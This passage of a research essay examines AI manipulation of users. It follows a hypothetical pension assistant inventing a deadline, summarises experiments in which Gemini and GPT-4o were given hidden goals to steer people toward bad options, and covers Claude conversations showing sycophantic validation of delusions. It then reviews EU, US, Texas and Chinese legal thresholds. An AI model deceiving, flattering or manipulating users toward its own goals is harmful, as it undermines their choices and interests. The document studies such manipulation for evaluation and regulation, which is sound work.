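*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines human control in terms of setting and achieving goals, and adds that people can lose control at one level but keep it at a higher one. If the assistant picks Maya's fund, she may still decide for herself when to retire. An evaluator could look for a gap at both levels by telling the assistant to favour early or late retirement, and later asking savers which fund they chose and what they want from retirement.

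### Value judgements that remain

The evaluator has to decide what counts as a reason. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that we accept much of what others tell us without consciously reasoning about it and often rely on useful mental shortcuts, so requiring conscious deliberation would be too strict. But if everything that affects a belief counted as a reason, no influence on beliefs would be manipulative.

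Someone also has to choose the delicate states, a choice that Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. If the developers of Maya's assistant protect only her moods, it still has an incentive to invent a deadline, because an invented deadline works by changing her beliefs. If they protect all her beliefs, the assistant is not rewarded for telling her the truth about charges. They would have to protect her only from false beliefs, and the training process would need a way to identify which of the assistant's statements are false.

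Finally, no formula determines how large a deviation must be to matter. A gap of 35 points may be harmless when people are choosing a colour scheme, whereas an additional 2 points in a close election could decide who governs. The threshold therefore depends partly on the stakes, and so on people's interests. But the evaluator needs to know those interests only roughly. For example, the evaluator may need to know that most people care more about their pensions than about colour schemes, but not how Maya would weigh early retirement against travel.

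## What experiments show about the two harms

If one of the two harms predicts the other, an evaluator who can measure only one can still estimate the other. Counting the false deadlines in an assistant's messages, for instance, would give a rough idea of how many savers the assistant leaves worse off. Researchers have begun to collect data on both manipulation and its effects, but they mostly use proxies for the harms.

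### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's model Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 participants. The studies covered public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how strongly they supported a policy, how they would divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred. They then learned more in one of three ways:

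- Under explicit steering, they talked to a model with a hidden goal of winning them over to one side and instructions to use particular manipulative cues.
- Under non-explicit steering, the model had a hidden goal but no instructions to use the cues. The researchers also told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- The control group read information cards, which also favoured one side.

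Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had two chances to act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, but participants didn't know this until the end.

The proxy for process harm was how often the model's replies contained at least one of the eight manipulative cues. The proxy for outcome harm was whether people changed their beliefs or acted on them. A belief counted as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the model's side moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. It counted as reversed if someone crossed the midpoint to the model's side.

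The table gives odds ratios, which compare each group with the people who read cards. In finance, 316 people under explicit steering strengthened their belief and 328 didn't, compared with 99 and 489 in the card group. The odds ratio is (316 ÷ 328) ÷ (99 ÷ 489), or 4.76. A ratio of 1 means the model did no better than the cards. An asterisk marks results whose 95 percent confidence interval includes 1.

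| Outcome | Steering | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Explicit | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04* |
| | Non-explicit | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
| Belief reversed | Explicit | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| | Non-explicit | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79* |
| Signed petition or asked for advice | Explicit | 1.34 | 1.20* | 1.07* |
| | Non-explicit | 1.25 | 1.16* | 1.05* |
| Committed money | Explicit | 1.25* | 1.52 | 1.16* |
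| | Non-explicit | 1.25* | 1.38 | 1.02* |

The model had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health. Part of the difference may come from the health cards, which imitated reviews from a focus group and changed people's beliefs more often than the cards in the other domains did.

Changes in belief and behaviour didn't always go together. In the health and policy studies, Indian participants were more likely than British and American ones to act on their opinions, but less likely to strengthen them.

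### Whether manipulative cues predicted success

Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy studies. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 percent of the model's replies under explicit steering and in 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering. The second figure shows that a model with a hidden goal will sometimes manipulate people without being told to.

Explicit steering worked about as well as non-explicit steering, which suggests that the cues were not the main reason people changed their minds. Under explicit steering, 56 percent of eligible participants strengthened their belief, compared with 55 percent under non-explicit steering, and 40 and 39 percent, respectively, signed the petition. None of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two groups. With about 1,200 people in each group, the petition results are compatible with a true difference of up to about 5 percentage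 points, so the cues may have helped a little.

Explicit steering worked significantly better in three of the eight comparisons in finance and health, all three about beliefs. Without cue counts for those domains, we can't tell whether additional cues caused the difference.

Individual cues had mixed associations with success. People were less likely to come to agree with the model in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on other sources of information. The model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, so this doesn't show that guilt backfires. Akbulut and colleagues also didn't correct these results for the number of comparisons, so some may be due to chance.

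The cue counts are also imprecise. The language model that counted them classified 94.8 percent of clear examples correctly, as judged by experts, but only 57.3 percent of difficult examples labelled by other people. Such errors could hide a link between cues and success in individual conversations, but they are less likely to explain why two groups with such different cue rates had nearly the same results.

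More likely, much of the persuasion came from information. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in which the amount of factual information in a chatbot's answers affected persuasion more than the model's size or whether it personalised its messages. Both steered models could offer arguments and facts, so even the one that used more cues may have persuaded people largely through these rather than through the cues.

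### Why a changed belief is not yet a harm

Akbulut and colleagues' proxy for outcome harm measures whether people changed, not whether the change was bad for them. Someone who moves money from the risky fund to the safe one may be making a mistake or correcting one. The finance participants also answered questions about their attitude to risk, and comparing these answers with their final choices would be a step towards measuring harm. But they answered the questions after the conversation, which might have changed their attitude.

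Research ethics limits how much harm such a study can involve. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so participants could give up only a small bonus. Losing that bonus falls well short of the "significant harm" that European law requires.

The policy results therefore show that cues poorly predict how many people an assistant *persuades*. Cues could still predict harm if the people an assistant won over by manipulation tended to end up worse off than those it won over honestly. This is plausible, since an assistant needs a false deadline more when it is selling a bad fund.

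### Assistants that pushed people towards worse options

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, came closer to measuring outcome harm by deciding in advance which options were bad. They assigned 233 people to either financial or emotional decisions. Each person played an imaginary user in three situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or falling out with a close friend, and rated four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

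In the financial situations, one option met the user's needs and budget. Another resembled an online scam, a third had unnecessary features and cost too much, and the fourth looked cheap but required a subscription whose cost eventually exceeded the budget. In the emotional situations, the best option was to deal with the problem actively, and the others were withdrawal, venting and self-blame.

All three assistants in the experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4o and had information about the participant's personality traits. The neutral assistant had instructions to help the participant. The second had a hidden goal, with 100 points for steering the participant to a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad options, and none for the best. The third had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

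| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial decisions** | | | |
| Shifted to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Shifted to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Found the assistant helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| **Emotional decisions** | | | |
| Shifted to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Shifted to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
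| Found the assistant helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for harmful shifts in financial decisions, 35.8 percent with the neutral assistant and 62.3 percent with the one that had a hidden goal. The paper's effect sizes match the figures in the table.

Giving the assistant a list of tactics barely changed how many people it moved to harmful options. This fits the policy results from Google DeepMind, where instructions to use manipulative cues added little once the model had a goal. The third assistant relied heavily on tactics that evoke pleasant feelings. In emotional decisions, it used one of these, "pleasure induction", in 45.8 percent of its replies and guilt trips in only 5.1 percent. Google DeepMind's eight cues include guilt but not pleasure, so an evaluator who counted only those cues would miss much of what this assistant did.

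Even with the neutral assistant, people shifted to a harmful option in more than a quarter of the financial decisions. Sabour and colleagues suggest that biases in the model may have influenced people even without a hidden goal. An evaluator who treated every bad choice as a sign of manipulation would have judged the neutral assistant manipulative too. The evidence of manipulation is that these shifts were 33 percentage points more common when the assistant had a hidden goal.

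Nobody in the trial bought anything or faced the consequences of a decision. Sabour and colleagues could call options harmful because they had written the imaginary user's needs themselves, which an evaluator can't do for Maya. Their judgement is also easier to accept for the fitness tracker than for the quarrel. Research may link withdrawal to worse mental health on average, but some people are better off keeping their distance from a particular friend.

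### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied conversations that people had with Claude outside experiments, during one week in December 2025. A language model rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of disempowerment potential. The frequencies below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Potential | Example of a severe case | Frequency of severe cases |
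|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | A user says she trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | A user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | About 1 in 6,000 |

Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software development. They calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

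A conversation can have the potential to distort a user's beliefs or actions without doing so, so the researchers also looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 percent of conversations and of action distortion in 0.018 percent. These figures are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

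Users asked Claude what to do or whether they were in the right, and Claude told them, usually without pushing them towards a goal of its own. Potential reality distortion most often occurred through sycophantic validation, in which Claude agreed with what users already believed. Such conversations can damage self-governance without the threats, guilt or false urgency that evaluators look for. If manipulation requires an attempt to steer someone, many of these conversations damage autonomy without being manipulative.

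In some conversations, both harms seem to have occurred. When users acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, the consequences included lost money, damaged relationships and legal trouble. But Sharma and colleagues had only the conversations, and couldn't observe what would have happened without Claude. They also measured distorted beliefs, judgements and actions rather than welfare, so we can't infer from their rates how often users ended up worse off.

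### Whether one harm can stand in for the other

On this evidence, neither harm reliably indicates the other. The policy studies found similar changes in belief at very different cue rates, and people in Sabour and colleagues' trial moved to worse options even with a neutral assistant. The evidence is stronger against using cue counts to predict harm than against any link between the two harms, because a count of eight cues may be a poor measure of how much an assistant impairs people's reasoning.

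A better test would vary the assistant's methods and the quality of the option it promotes separately. Sabour and colleagues varied them together, since their manipulative assistants always promoted bad options. Their comparison resembles that of Case A with Case D and leaves out Case B, where the assistant manipulates Maya into something good for her. Researchers could add one assistant that manipulates people towards the best option and another that argues for a bad option without knowing it is bad. They could then measure how well people understood their choice, how good the choice was, and whether the two were correlated.

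It would also help to measure how people are doing weeks later. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues (both 2025), neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being. The second is titled *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. We can't assume that an assistant's advice did people good because they followed it, but the lack of a benefit doesn't show that the advice harmed them or that anyone manipulated them.

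### User approval as a measure

User ratings appear to be a poor substitute for measuring either harm, although companies already collect them. In Google DeepMind's policy studies, people rated the model's helpfulness at an average of 4.24 out of 5 under explicit steering and 4.25 under non-explicit steering, although it used manipulative cues more than three times as often under explicit steering. On average, participants in policy and finance also agreed that the chatbot's "main priority was helping me make the best decision for myself", with mean ratings between 3.5 and 3.8, even though the model had a hidden goal in every conversation.

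Approval was also a poor sign of bad choices in the emotional decisions that Sabour and colleagues studied. The assistant with a hidden goal moved more than three times as many people to harmful options as the neutral one, but almost the same share of participants found each one helpful. Ratings were more informative in financial decisions, where 97.5 percent found the neutral assistant helpful, compared with 78.9 percent for the assistant with tactics. Without being asked, 28.9 percent of the latter group also mentioned signs of a hidden motive. But a company with no neutral assistant for comparison might well be satisfied with a rating of 78.9 percent.

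Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received above-average approval for all three kinds of disempowerment. Approval was below average when there were signs that a user had actually made a distorted value judgement or acted against their values, but above average when users had actually adopted false beliefs.

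Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations and didn't ask the same people twice, so their results don't show that users approve at first and change their minds later. They also used regret as one of the signs of distorted judgements and actions, so the low ratings for those conversations partly reflect how they were selected. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative, because they suggest that these users hadn't noticed the distortion. Asking for a second rating a month later wouldn't help unless the person had learned the truth by then.

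Ratings also affect training, because developers often use a preference model, which learns from people's judgements to score possible answers. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected those scored highest by a preference model that Anthropic had trained to value helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Selecting from more answers hardly changed the share that were disempowering. This suggests that developers who want to reduce disempowerment should score it separately instead of expecting general approval to filter it out. However, the automated grader was noisy and the prompts were artificial, so the result doesn't show how often training goes wrong in practice.

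## How much harm the law requires

Researchers testing an assistant can stop once they have shown that it changes people's choices. An authority that wants to fine the company behind it may have to prove more. Depending on the law, the authority must show that the influence impaired someone's choice, changed a decision, caused a certain amount of harm or had a harmful purpose. Each extra requirement excludes some cases. For example, a harm requirement excludes Case B, where the assistant lies to Maya and she gains.

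Legislators can require harm without making it part of the definition of manipulation. They may agree that the assistant manipulates Maya in Case B and still want to punish only manipulation that hurts people. Posner takes a similar view when he denies a remedy for harmless manipulation.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act has one of the most demanding tests. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, divide the ban in Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must hold:

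1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially. People become appreciably less able to make an informed decision, and so decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. Their distorted behaviour causes significant harm to them, to someone else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

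The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and the penalties on 2 August 2025, according to *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, but the firm expects courts and authorities to find them persuasive. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

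The Act doesn't define any of the three kinds of technique. The European Commission understands manipulative techniques as those designed or objectively aiming to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. A technique can qualify even if the target knows about the influence, provided she can't control or resist it. This is broader than the account by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who hold that manipulation has to be hidden, and it could cover an assistant that openly nags.

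The Commission reads "purposefully" to cover manipulation that nobody intended. A system may have picked up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learned to game the ratings people gave its answers. Maya's assistant could therefore meet the second condition even if nobody at the company had thought of false deadlines. The Commission makes an exception for behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions against significant harm. A chatbot that occasionally makes things up may also fall outside the ban if the provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. An assistant that simply got the pension rules wrong might fall under this exception.

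For the third condition, an authority asks how the technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. If the system tailors its messages to each user, the authority can consider individual users instead. This exception is likely to matter for chatbots. The effect need not have occurred yet. If Maya ignores the false deadline, the company can still be liable, because the deadline was capable of misleading her.

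The third condition is close to the autonomy condition and the fourth is close to the interests condition, so the ban roughly corresponds to a definition that requires both. The main difference is that harm to someone other than the manipulated person is enough to meet the fourth condition. An assistant that manipulated a man into attacking his neighbour could meet it even if the man came to no harm.

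Article 5(1)(b) covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion and significant harm, but an authority doesn't have to show that the system impaired an informed decision. The Commission explains that these people may already be less able to make one. In one example, an algorithm advertises predatory financial products to people in poor postcodes who are desperate for money. Temporary unemployment and heavy debt may count as vulnerabilities, but loneliness doesn't because anyone can be lonely. A case about a companion app that exploits lonely users would therefore have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

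### Significant harm

The Act doesn't define "significant harm" either. The European Commission says the term includes physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. It tells authorities to consider how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how it combines with other harms, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Serious injuries qualify, but bruises and temporary discomfort generally don't.

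An auditor could look for these kinds of harm without a value model, which makes the test usable, but the test works better for some losses than for others. Omar, whose streaming service changed his tastes, has lost evenings with his friends and is content with his new life. He has no injury, diagnosis or debt to show an authority.

Harm can build up slowly. The Commission notes that psychological harm may accumulate without being apparent at first, and gives the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent on it. Pension charges are a simpler example. Suppose in Case A Maya moves €20,000 from a fund that grows by 5 percent a year to one that grows by 4 percent because of its higher charges.

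| Time since the switch | Old fund | Expensive fund | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | €21,000 | €20,800 | €200 |
| 30 years | €86,439 | €64,868 | €21,571 |

An authority that looked only at the first year might dismiss Maya's loss as minor, but over thirty years it would grow to a quarter of her savings. The words "reasonably likely" let the authority act on the thirty-year loss before she retires, though it would have to defend its assumption that she would otherwise have stayed in the old fund throughout.

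Harm can also be spread thinly over many people. Suppose an assistant uses false deadlines to get a million customers to overpay by €5 each. They lose €5 million in total, though no one loses much. The guidelines are hard to apply here because the Commission says that the number of people affected is relevant, but also that the individual effects must always be "material and significant in each case". If authorities follow the second statement, a company could take a large sum from the public without breaking this rule.

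Authorities must also ask whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took measures to prevent it. For example, a well-being chatbot intended to help people live healthily might exploit some users' weaknesses and push them to exercise without rest or water. If a user has a heart attack, the Commission thinks the ban can apply even though the provider never intended the harm. The Commission excludes harm from outside causes that the provider couldn't foresee or control, such as a stock market crash after honest advice, which might happen in Case C.

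### Manipulation and persuasion outside the ban

The guidelines contain a close match for Case B. A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, and they feel some discomfort and stress as they quit. The European Commission says the chatbot isn't likely to cause significant harm, because the long-term health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. The ban therefore doesn't apply. The Commission reaches the same conclusion about training software that tricks employees with fake phishing emails.

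In these examples, the Commission treats the techniques as manipulative, or at least subliminal, before it considers harm, so harm is a condition for the ban and not for the label. Because the Commission measures harm on balance, an authority has to weigh gains against losses. This is easy with smoking, but harder if Maya has to give up travelling while she is young for a larger pension at 65. An authority that cleared the assistant because saving is good for people would be making the kind of judgement about other people's lives that worries Tarsney.

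Lawful persuasion is also outside the ban. The Commission describes a persuasive system as one that explains its aims and how it works, gives relevant and accurate information, and helps people evaluate that information for themselves. Such a system may appeal to feelings as well as reason. The assistant in Cases C and D fits this description if Maya knows its aims. If it gave her accurate reasons but concealed a commission, it would no longer fit, but the ban would apply only if the other conditions were also met.

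Consent can also matter. The Commission accepts a language course that uses subliminal techniques if the company is open about them and users freely agree. Omar's streaming service couldn't claim this kind of consent just because he clicked "accept" on general terms.

### Whether the threshold is too high

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the harm requirement in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), when the Commission's draft covered only subliminal techniques that caused physical or psychological harm. They argued that harm can be hard to prove because it can accumulate without any single event serious enough to cross a threshold. The European Parliament later had manipulative and deceptive techniques added to the ban (Future of Privacy Forum, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*). The final version also covers financial harm and harm to groups,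 and the Commission tells authorities to consider cumulative effects. These changes answer part of the criticism, but an authority must still connect the technique to a changed decision and the decision to a serious harm.

That connection is hard to establish for any one person. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, people shifted to harmful options much more often when the assistant had a hidden goal, but some also did with the neutral one. So some of the shifts under the hidden goal would probably have happened anyway, and nobody can tell which ones. An authority investigating a real product would usually have no neutral version to compare it with. It can rely on likely harm instead of proving what happened to Maya, but it still needs some evidence of how the system affects people in general.

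The threshold exists partly because the penalties are so large. The European Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because violations interfere most with other people's freedom and carry the highest fines. Without a harm requirement, a company might risk a fine of 7 percent of its turnover over a chatbot that used flattery to get people to floss. The threshold also fits the structure of the Act, which imposes stricter rules on riskier systems. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that legislators reserved bans for practices that always endanger fundamental rights and EU values.

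Another reason is that other laws still apply, and the Commission stresses that a practice the AI Act doesn't ban may be unlawful under them. This reason is a good one in the case of Maya's pension, since consumer law covers false deadlines whether or not they do serious harm. It is weaker outside commerce. Suppose a campaign's chatbot tricks people into changing their vote. They lose no money and suffer no injury, and consumer law doesn't apply because nobody is selling them anything. EU rules on political advertising restrict how campaigns target people, but a false statement in a conversation could comply with them.

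Some of the clearest enforcement against AI companions and deceptive design has come under other laws. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million for breaches such as failing to keep children out. Because the authority relied on data protection law, it didn't have to prove that the chatbot had manipulated anyone or caused significant harm.

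### European rules that protect choice

The third condition of the AI Act's ban comes almost word for word from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which has governed how businesses in the EU treat consumers since 2005. Under the directive, a misleading practice is unlawful if it is likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision" that she wouldn't otherwise have taken. Such decisions include whether to buy something, on what terms, and whether to keep it. As the European Commission points out, an authority doesn't have to prove that the practice changed anyone's behaviour, and the directive sets no threshold of significant harm. Even accurate information can be misleading if the business presents it in a way that distorts the decision.

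The directive also has a blacklist of practices that are always unfair. One item is falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very limited time in order to get an immediate decision. An authority doesn't need to show that a listed practice was even likely to change anyone's decision. Case A fits this item closely, and the company couldn't defend itself by showing that the expensive fund had unexpectedly done well. Case B probably fits too, regardless of Maya's gain, if the assistant belongs to a pension provider that is inventing a time limit on its own offer.

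This protection covers only commercial practices, and its benchmark is an "average consumer" who is reasonably well informed and careful. A trick that works on one anxious customer in fifty might therefore be allowed, unless the business was targeting anxious people. However, the Commission notes that the EU's Court of Justice has accepted that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions.

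The Digital Services Act protects choice more directly. Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. An authority doesn't have to prove harm or even a changed decision. But the article doesn't apply to practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the General Data Protection Regulation already covers, so most sales tricks and most misleading privacy menus fall outside it. Small companies are also generally exempt. A private chat with a pension assistant probably isn't an online platform, because platforms spread users' content to the public.

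Breaching Article 25 of the Digital Services Act can still lead to a fine. In December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million for three breaches of the Act. One was deceptive design, because anyone could pay for the blue checkmark that users took as a sign of a verified account. The Commission didn't need to show that any user had lost money by trusting a checkmark.

### The planned Digital Fairness Act

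On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act In Focus* (2026) explains that the Act would ban online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour, and that it would apply to every business that sells to consumers. That would close much of the gap left by the carve-outs in the Digital Services Act.

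The proposal extends the blacklist. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) counts 52 practices that would always be unfair, and ten examples of dark patterns, including false claims of scarcity. An authority could enforce these rules without calculating what any customer lost. The Commission nevertheless justifies the package partly by the money it would save consumers. Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026) reports that the Commission expects savings of up to €13.7 billion a year. This justification resembles Sunstein's welfarist argument for a general rule against manipulation.

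One part of the proposal does require harm. According to The Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026), businesses couldn't set personalised prices using profiles of people they know to be children or vulnerable consumers if this was reasonably likely to harm those people. As the article describes the rule, the harm wouldn't have to be significant.

The proposal would also help people like Omar by requiring businesses to let adults switch off autoplay, notifications unrelated to their own activity, and features that simulate personal relationships. Regulators then wouldn't have to decide whether Omar's new tastes are good for him. But a switch is most useful before his tastes change, because afterwards he may see no reason to use it. Some members of the European Parliament want addictive features to be off until the user turns them on. One of them, Kim van Sparrentak,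 called the Commission's weaker version a "historic mistake", as The Brussels Times reports in *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. If people tend to keep the settings they are given, having these features off by default would leave many more of them with their old habits.

The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the text of the Digital Fairness Act. According to *Inside The EU's Planned Digital Fairness Act* (2026), in The Legal 500, it isn't expected to be in force before the end of 2028. *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), also in The Legal 500, notes that the AI Act would prevail where the two laws conflicted. They don't seem to conflict over false deadlines, since a company can obey both by not inventing any.

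### American tests

California comes closest to writing the autonomy condition into law. Its privacy statute defines a dark pattern as an interface with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Consent that a business obtains through such an interface doesn't count. State regulations add that the designer's intent isn't decisive. A regulator doesn't need evidence that anyone was worse off. However, the definition applies only in privacy law, so it would help Maya if the assistant tricked her into sharing her bank records, but not into buying a fund.

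The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, has separate tests for unfairness and deception. A practice is unfair if three things are true:

- It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
- They can't reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

Substantial injury usually means financial loss or damage to health or safety. The FTC's *Policy Statement on Unfairness* (1980) says that emotional effects alone won't ordinarily be enough, but that a small harm to many people can be substantial. The FTC could therefore pursue the assistant that took €5 from each of a million customers more easily than an authority applying the AI Act could.

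The case against Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, shows how the test works. In 2022, the FTC alleged that confusing buttons had led players to buy things by accident, for instance while trying to wake the game from sleep mode. Many of the charges were small, but the total number was large. Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds. Because the players hadn't wanted the purchases, the FTC could treat the charges as losses without asking how much each player valued an in-game costume.

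Deception has no separate injury requirement. Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choices. The FTC reasoned that consumers are injured if they would have chosen differently without the deception, and concluded that "injury and materiality are different names for the same concept".

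On this reasoning, Maya is injured in Case B simply because the lie changed her decision. This is a legal version of counting lost autonomy as harm, and it likewise makes a separate harm requirement redundant. A consumer agency can sensibly presume injury in such cases, since people who would have chosen differently usually had reasons. But the presumption is wrong about Maya's welfare, because she ends up better off.

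Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, has a section on manipulating human behaviour. The section forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to get people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. It covers neither Case A nor Case B, however much money Maya loses. It can apply even if nobody is hurt, but the state's attorney general has to show that the developer had one of these aims. If a chatbot learned by itself to encourage self-harm, the developer might be liable in the EU for failing to prevent it, but not under the Texas section.

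The intent requirement protects developers from punishment for accidents. It also gives them little reason to look for accidents, since a company that never tests its chatbot has fewer documents that could reveal what it knew.

### China's rules on human-like chatbots

China has had rules since July 2026 for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. The draft rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 prohibited providers from damaging users' mental health through emotional manipulation, which is a harm-based rule. They also prohibited providers from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions, and this rule set no minimum amount of harm.

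Whether the second rule forbids Case B depends on what makes a decision unreasonable. If the decision itself has to be bad, the rule allows Case B, because saving more was sensible for Maya. If deciding for a bad reason is enough, as in Renzo's version of the autonomy condition, the rule forbids it. These rules probably wouldn't cover a plain pension assistant anyway, but they might cover a companion app that also sold pensions.

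### Thresholds for the most capable models

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, concerns much larger harms. Signatories that develop the most capable AI models must assess the risk of harmful manipulation, defined as the risk of enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. The methods include persuasion and personalised targeting as well as deception. One false deadline for one saver is far too small to qualify, but a model that could run the political campaign described above might well qualify, even if no individual voter was worse off.

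Google DeepMind sets its own threshold in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a policy for deciding when a model needs additional safeguards. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the critical level for harmful manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale".

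By contrast, the company's researchers, Akbulut and colleagues, count even a single manipulative cue in a reply as process harm, whether or not it affects anyone. Developers can use a cue count to see that a model behaves badly, while the framework is meant to identify when a model has become dangerous. But a model could use few recognisable cues and still be persuasive enough to reach the critical level, so a low count shouldn't reassure the people who apply the framework.

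### Cases A and B under the main rules

The table applies if a business runs the assistant and Maya is its customer. It doesn't cover the special rules for selling investments and insurance, which often require sellers to act in the customer's best interests.

| Rule | What an authority must show | Case A: false deadline, loss | Case B: false deadline, gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A manipulative or deceptive technique, an impaired and changed decision, and significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of these effects | Banned if the likely loss is significant | Not banned |
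| EU consumer law, blacklist | A false time limit meant to get an immediate decision | Banned | Probably banned |
| EU consumer law, misleading practices | False information likely to change an average consumer's decision | Banned | Banned |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | A platform interface that deceives people or impairs their choices | Left to consumer law | Left to consumer law |
| California privacy law | An interface that substantially impairs autonomy | Applies only to privacy choices | Applies only to privacy choices |
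| FTC, unfairness | Substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh | Probably unlawful if losses are large or widespread | Lawful |
| FTC, deception | A misleading claim likely to affect people's choices | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Texas AI law | Intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime | Not covered | Not covered |

The rules that forbid Case B are also much easier to enforce in Case A. To use the EU blacklist, an authority needs the transcript, the real pension rules and some sign that the deadline was meant to hurry Maya. For the other rules on deception, it also has to argue that people care about deadlines, which few people would dispute.

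Under the AI Act, the transcript and the pension rules prove only that the company used the technique. The authority also needs evidence that a false deadline changes what savers do, ideally from a comparison with savers who didn't receive one. It must then estimate how much savers lose relative to what they would otherwise have had, which raises the problems of measuring counterfactual harm. The FTC faces similar questions about losses when it alleges unfairness, and the company may argue that customers could have avoided the injury by checking the pension scheme's website. A Texas prosecutor would instead need evidence of the developer's aim, such as instructions to the model or internal messages.

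The company holds much of this evidence. A company that has tested false deadlines against honest reminders knows how many more funds it sells with the deadlines. According to The Legal 500, Article 34 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would let courts and regulators order a company to provide evidence of how a practice is designed, how it works and how it affects consumers. Trade secrets would remain protected, but if the company refused to produce its test results, the court could hold the refusal against it.
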